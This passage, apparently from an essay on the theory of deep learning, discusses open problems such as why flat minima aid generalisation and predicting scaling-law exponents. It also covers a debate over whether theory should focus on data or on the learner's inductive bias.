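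Simon and colleagues' list of open problems shows much the same gap. They ask whether training minimises some measure of complexity and, if so, which one; why avoiding sharp minima sometimes improves generalisation; and what a theory of natural data would look like. They expect a theory to answer such questions within the next decade. The most demanding test on their list is to predict the exponents of scaling laws in advance, because a theory that only fits known results couldn't pass it.

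The reader who compared programming with turbine design thinks theorists should now concentrate on the data, because sophisticated theories of the learning process have explained so little about the best language models. The sceptic replies that generalisation depends just as much on the learner's inductive bias. Cagnetta and colleagues' results support him. On the same hierarchical data, deep networks did well only if they could learn features, so a theory of the data alone couldn't have predicted which networks would succeed.
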